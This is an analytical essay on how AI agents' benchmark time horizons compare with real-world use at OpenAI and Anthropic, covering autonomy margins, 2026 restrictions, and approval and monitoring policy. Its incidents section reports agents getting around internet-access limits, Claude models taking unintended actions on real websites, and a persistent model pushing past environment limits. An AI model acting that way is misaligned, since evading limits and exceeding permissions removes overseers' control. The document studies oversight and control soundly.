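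Faster agents fit more work into 45 seconds, so the work per turn can grow even while the median turn length stays flat. When the agent spends nearly the whole turn writing, a user who switches to Anthropic's Fast Mode gets 1.3 doublings more work per turn without leaving the agent alone any longer.

### The growth in the amount of agent work

The amount of work people give agents is growing much faster than the horizon. At OpenAI, agent run time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, by October 2026. The lower figure probably dates from the spring, because OpenAI says its agents' total run time was below its researchers' working hours before June. Run time doubled about every six weeks if the rise started in May, or every two months if it started in March.

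OpenAI's September report provides a rough check. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The October figure counts calendar days, so for a five-day week it equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday. That rise over about two months also implies a doubling time of six or seven weeks.

Spending grew even faster, though not smoothly. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median researcher's daily use at about $50 in April and $150 in June, then flat into July, then about $600 by late August. OpenAI gives $2,400 for October, which is 48 times the April figure, or a doubling about every month. But spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they delegate no more work.

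The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is at least 4.7 doublings. The share can't keep growing this way, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

None of these figures measures how long agents work unaided, because a researcher can run eleven agents instead of one without any turn getting longer. However, running more agents means less supervision for each. In the spring, a researcher could in principle have watched every hour that agents ran, but by October that was impossible.

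Outside the labs, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures measure how much people use agents, but they aren't evidence of how long agents work alone.

### Fitting a trend to OpenAI's success rates

Success rates by task length come closest to METR's measure. OpenAI published two such rates for March and two for October. METR's formula can convert each pair into a rough horizon for that month.

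Each rate is again placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its band, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. These points are one doubling apart, so the difference between their log-odds is the slope per doubling. Dividing the log-odds at 2.8 hours by the slope gives the number of doublings from there to the 50% horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% (log-odds −1.21) | 46% (log-odds −0.16) |
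| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% (log-odds −1.90) | 35% (log-odds −0.62) |
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings in seven months, which is one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew by 0.4 of a doubling, which is one every 19 months.

The slower figure matches Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark charts predicted. But the two growth rates come from the same four numbers. They differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. On a flatter curve, task length has to fall further for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, so the 80% horizon barely moved.

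The fit has two unknowns and two data points per month, so it passes through the points exactly and gives no sign of how wrong it might be. Changing the assumptions shows how little holds the 80% trend in place:

| Assumption | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 5.0 months | 19 months |
| October rate for 4–8-hour tasks is 30%, not 35% | 4.6 months | 4.7 months |
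| Nobody could have finished a fifth of the tasks in either month | 3.9 months | 6.0 months |

A five-point error in one rate would cut the 80% doubling time from 19 months to under five but would hardly change the 50% doubling time. If the slope had stayed at METR's typical 0.6, the doubling time would be 4.0 months using the shorter band alone and 3.3 months using the longer band alone, close to the benchmark's.

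Changes in what researchers delegate probably bias the trend the other way. If success rose partly because researchers got better at choosing which tasks to delegate, the real doubling time is longer than five months.

The gap between this horizon and METR's has not clearly changed either. In March the leading public estimate was 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, about 14 times OpenAI's 51 minutes. In October a 40-hour horizon was 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. The gap seems to have widened slightly, but given Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the March ratio could have been anywhere from 6 to 78.

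Naam's evidence for a rapidly widening gap therefore depends on the least stable number in the comparison. He may still be right, but METR's 80% horizon was nearly flat for much of 2025 and then jumped, so a few months of slow growth at 80% don't establish a lasting trend.

### Why the measures disagree

Since each measure has its own doubling time, converting them all to monthly growth makes the spread easier to see:

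| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 10% |
| METR's 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days | 27% |
| Claude Code, median turn | none | about 0% |
| Claude Code, 99.9th percentile to early January | 3.5 to 4 months | 19–22% |
| Claude Code, 99.9th percentile to mid-February | 6 months | 12% |
| OpenAI, agent run time per researcher | 6 weeks to 2 months | 42–63% |
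| OpenAI, 50% horizon from success rates | 5 months | 15% |
| OpenAI, 80% horizon from success rates | 19 months | 4% |

A median describes ordinary requests, and people may keep making small requests however capable agents become. An extreme percentile describes the most ambitious users, but it falls when many new users join. Total volume grows whenever people start more agents. Only the success rates describe what agents finish, so they are the best match for a time horizon. At 50% success, they suggest that real work has grown at about the benchmark's pace or somewhat more slowly, but the available data can't show which.

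Waiting would help, but slowly. Over the four months that Naam considers, doubling times of 3.5 and 5 months would widen the gap by only 27%, far less than the uncertainty in any single horizon.

OpenAI could settle much of this with data it already collects. It would need to publish monthly success rates by both type and length of task, then recalculate them with March's mix of tasks held constant. The recalculated rates would stay flat if researchers had merely handed over more of the easy work. Publishing rates for tasks shorter than two hours would also help, because nobody would then have to extrapolate to find the 80% horizon.

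Anthropic could extend its turn-length series past February for a fixed group of users, plot each model separately, and estimate how long each job would take a person.

A month-by-month comparison would need time horizons for the same model versions that produced the usage records, measured by METR or by the developer using METR's tasks. METR says it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases. OpenAI's researchers also use internal models that METR's public chart doesn't cover.

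## What happens if the unused margin is real

Until companies publish such comparisons, nobody can say how much of the gap between tests and use is spare ability. If some of it is, agents built on existing models could do more work alone than they do now, at a success rate their deployers would accept. The consequences depend on why this margin goes unused, because some of the reasons could disappear suddenly and others are deliberate choices.

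### Untried, distrusted or deliberately restricted

Some autonomy goes unused because nobody has tried to use it. At OpenAI, the legal, finance and recruiting departments moved most of their AI use to Codex only around April 2026, later than other staff but much faster. OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. The speed of the switch suggests that the agent could already do much of the work when these departments first tried it, although Codex was also improving. The 85% figure overstates the change, because agents write far more text than chatbots. If an agent job uses 20 times as many tokens as a chat question, 85% of tokens corresponds to only about 22% of requests.

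Users withhold autonomy too, from habit or distrust. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in May 2026 in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, argued that a new record on METR's tests wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. If the companies are right to doubt the agents, there is no unused margin. Other users want to do certain things themselves. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set Claude Code not to send messages or emails on its own because he doesn't like it acting for him when he communicates with another person. A more reliable agent probably wouldn't change his mind.

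Developers also restrict agents on purpose. In late September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Whether this counts as unused capability depends on whether staying within bounds is part of the job, and I think it is. A careful deployer couldn't leave an agent alone if it finished more work by exceeding its permissions, so a measure that ignores unauthorised behaviour would overstate the margin.

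The table lists what would identify each cause and what could remove it without a new model.

| Why autonomy goes unused | Evidence that would show it | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried | Newcomers' first attempts succeed about as often as established users' | A competitor's example, a price cut |
| Habit | Users keep whatever setting they start with | A changed default |
| Distrust | Users switch back to close supervision, but relax it when mistakes become easier to undo | Better controls, a published track record |
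| Deliberate restriction | The same model does more in a sealed environment | The developer's decision |

A company could separate habit from distrust by giving new users different defaults at random. Suppose half start with automatic approval and half with manual, and after a month 70% of the first half and 30% of the second are using automatic approval. If nobody rejects a setting merely because it is the default, 30% of users would choose automatic approval under either default, 30% would choose manual approval under either default, and 40% would keep whichever they were given. The company would still have to compare the two halves' results, because people can accept a default that serves them badly.

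### How quickly a margin could close

Claude Code's change of default in August 2026 is the best-documented case. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the old default "purposefully conservative" and says it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic says Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with auto mode as it did under the old default. The longest Claude Code turns took 3.5 to 4 months to double in late 2025. At that pace, a ninefold increase, which is a little over three doublings, would have taken about a year.

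The ninefold figure probably overstates how much more freedom users have given agents. If a session has eight permission prompts for every question that needs a real answer, removing the prompts makes the stretches between interruptions nine times as long, but the person still answers the same number of real questions.

Output rose much less. Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Even at face value, the figure suggests that waiting for approval wasn't the main limit on what engineers produced.

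The new default reduced autonomy for some users. People who had been skipping permission checks get an automated check if they switch to auto mode. Auto mode also sets aside the broad approval rules that many people had written. In late October Anthropic began extending the default beyond Claude Code to most of its Claude apps.

Better harnesses and lower prices could lead people to use more of agents' unused ability just as quickly. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings. An eight-hour overnight run costs about $420 at the rate OpenAI's researchers spend. If prices fell to a fifth of that level, the run would cost about $85, less than the $120 cost of an engineer for one hour. Firms that couldn't justify overnight runs might then start them within days.

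A competitor's example could have the same effect. If one company's agents deliver finished work every morning, its rivals have a reason to try the same, and they can usually buy the same agents. Some users don't wait for the vendor. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released it. His version approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

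The effects of these changes multiply, so if a new default, a better harness and a price cut each doubled the work people leave to agents, the total would rise eightfold. METR's chart would not change, because the models would be the same.

### Restrictions that developers imposed in 2026

While Anthropic was loosening its default, OpenAI was restricting its most capable models inside its own research organisation. The table gives the main dates.

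| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained agents | It restored the service with tighter limits, and paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security environments | Researchers moved computing to other models |
| 20 September | OpenAI stopped a training run, then paused other work with its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
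| 9 October | Anthropic announced tighter limits on live internet access in its internal evaluations | The limits stay until Anthropic can show that its safeguards are reliable |

The September pause went furthest. After an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Agents can't work without tools, so the pause cut those models' exercised autonomy to almost nothing without changing their abilities.

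The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed weaknesses and strengthened its monitoring. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will still train its most advanced models without the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI hasn't explained which safeguards would qualify.

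OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the fixes worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, had not verified the fixes.

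Anthropic's October restriction followed a review of cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Anthropic still moved some evaluations offline and discontinued others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

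Restricting one model doesn't necessarily reduce the total work that AI systems do. In the week after OpenAI confined Astra, the computing that researchers used for experiments with models of its class fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction lowered the autonomy of the strongest models, but researchers used most of the freed computing for other models.

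OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company with competitors has a strong motive to end such restrictions early. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult.

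### A buffer for oversight

People who want to keep a margin value the time it gives them. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, it said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. If agents can do four times as much alone as people let them, capability is two doublings ahead of use. People who doubled their delegation every seven months would need 14 months to catch up, even if capability stopped growing. They could use those months to find faults while agents still work in short stretches under supervision. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, teams of agents tested its defences and found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired before training resumed.

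The extra time is useful only if somebody uses it to work on oversight. OpenAI says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and Fortune reports that many safety experts share the doubt. The margin also shrinks when use speeds up. OpenAI's researchers have shown agent run time doubling every two months, and at that rate a fourfold margin would last four months.

Too much caution can also slow the learning that oversight depends on. OpenAI argues that it can use what it learns from deployment to strengthen evaluations and safeguards before it widens access. If no agent ever runs for a day, nobody learns how day-long runs go wrong. This is a good reason to allow some long runs under close observation, but not to allow them for everyone at once.

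The buffer argument is much stronger for restrictions a developer chose than for a margin that exists because users haven't changed a setting. Nobody decided how large the accidental margin should be or can keep it in place when users change their minds.

### A risk of sudden closure

A margin can also make agents look safer than they are. Overseers base their expectations on the runs they have seen, and a sudden rise in autonomy produces many runs of a kind they have rarely seen. Suppose a thousand of a product's million daily runs are long, and one long run in 10,000 has a serious fault. The fault appears about once every ten days, so a support team may treat each case as an isolated oddity. If a new default raises the number of long runs to 50,000 a day, the same fault appears five times a day, even though the model is no worse.

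Longer runs can also expose behaviour that never appeared in short ones. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a limit in their environment, while a new, more persistent model often kept trying to get past it. Someone who had watched only the earlier models would have expected the new one to stop. Users could make the same mistake about an existing model if a harness or instruction makes it persist.

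Closing the margin in steps gives a company the chance to notice problems while fewer people are affected. Anthropic released auto mode first as a preview for one type of customer, then made it the default for individuals and small teams, while large companies still had to opt in. But this approach works only when one party controls the release. No company controls when a rival cuts its prices or when thousands of firms decide to copy a competitor that runs agents overnight.

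On its own, this argument favours a smaller margin, because an agent that people already use close to its limits is less likely to surprise them. I find the argument persuasive when the margin comes from habit or untried uses. It is weaker when the developer restricts the agent deliberately, because the developer then knows which ability it is holding back and can test it before release.

### Lost value

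If agents could reliably do more, people are doing tedious work they could delegate. OpenAI argues that greater capability makes more work worth doing, because a business can fix a process that used to need too much specialist time. Needless supervision also costs money. Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to permission prompts. Answering a hundred prompts at 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes, which at $120 an hour is $50 per engineer per day, not counting the interruptions to other work.

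Both companies earn more when customers use agents more, which is a reason to trust their figures for unused potential somewhat less. The value of that potential also depends on how reliable the agents are and how long their results take to check. If an agent often fails, letting it run unattended is mainly useful where someone can quickly tell good work from bad.

Defenders of caution add that firms can recover from lost time more easily than from some mistakes. A company that adopts overnight agents six months late loses six months of the benefit, but an agent that deletes customer records may do permanent damage. Delay isn't always safer, though. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help with alignment and defence against dangerous AI systems, and holding those agents back would slow that work.

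### Whether to require approval of every action

The most concrete policy question is whether regulators should keep people in control by requiring them to approve each action an agent takes. Anthropic advised against this in a February study, arguing that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", because experienced users move from approving single actions to watching and intervening. In its view, people need to be able to monitor an agent effectively and step in.

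Anthropic's later experiment gives this advice much better support. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve. When Anthropic showed each of its 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, they caught 143, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it had allowed. Requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%. Manual approval let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode, so agents could run many more commands in auto mode before more dangerous ones got through in total.

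The result may not apply everywhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product, and it acknowledged in February that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the output before release. In medicine or law, checking a result often takes the same expertise as producing it, so a person who lets the agent act and watches for trouble may not recognise it in time.

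Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, go further, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk rises with autonomy. Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute them. An automated check that outperforms a tired reviewer can still miss one dangerous command in nine, and those misses do more damage when the agent has access to more. Their argument doesn't require a person to approve every action, since an agent that a person can stop and redirect isn't fully autonomous.

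Anthropic's data better fit a narrower rule that has people approve a few consequential decisions. Users reject a much larger share of Claude's plans than of its permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but people also seem to read them. One engineer at the software company Gusto normally uses auto mode but turns it off and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and a regulator could require it for those changes without bringing back a hundred prompts a day.
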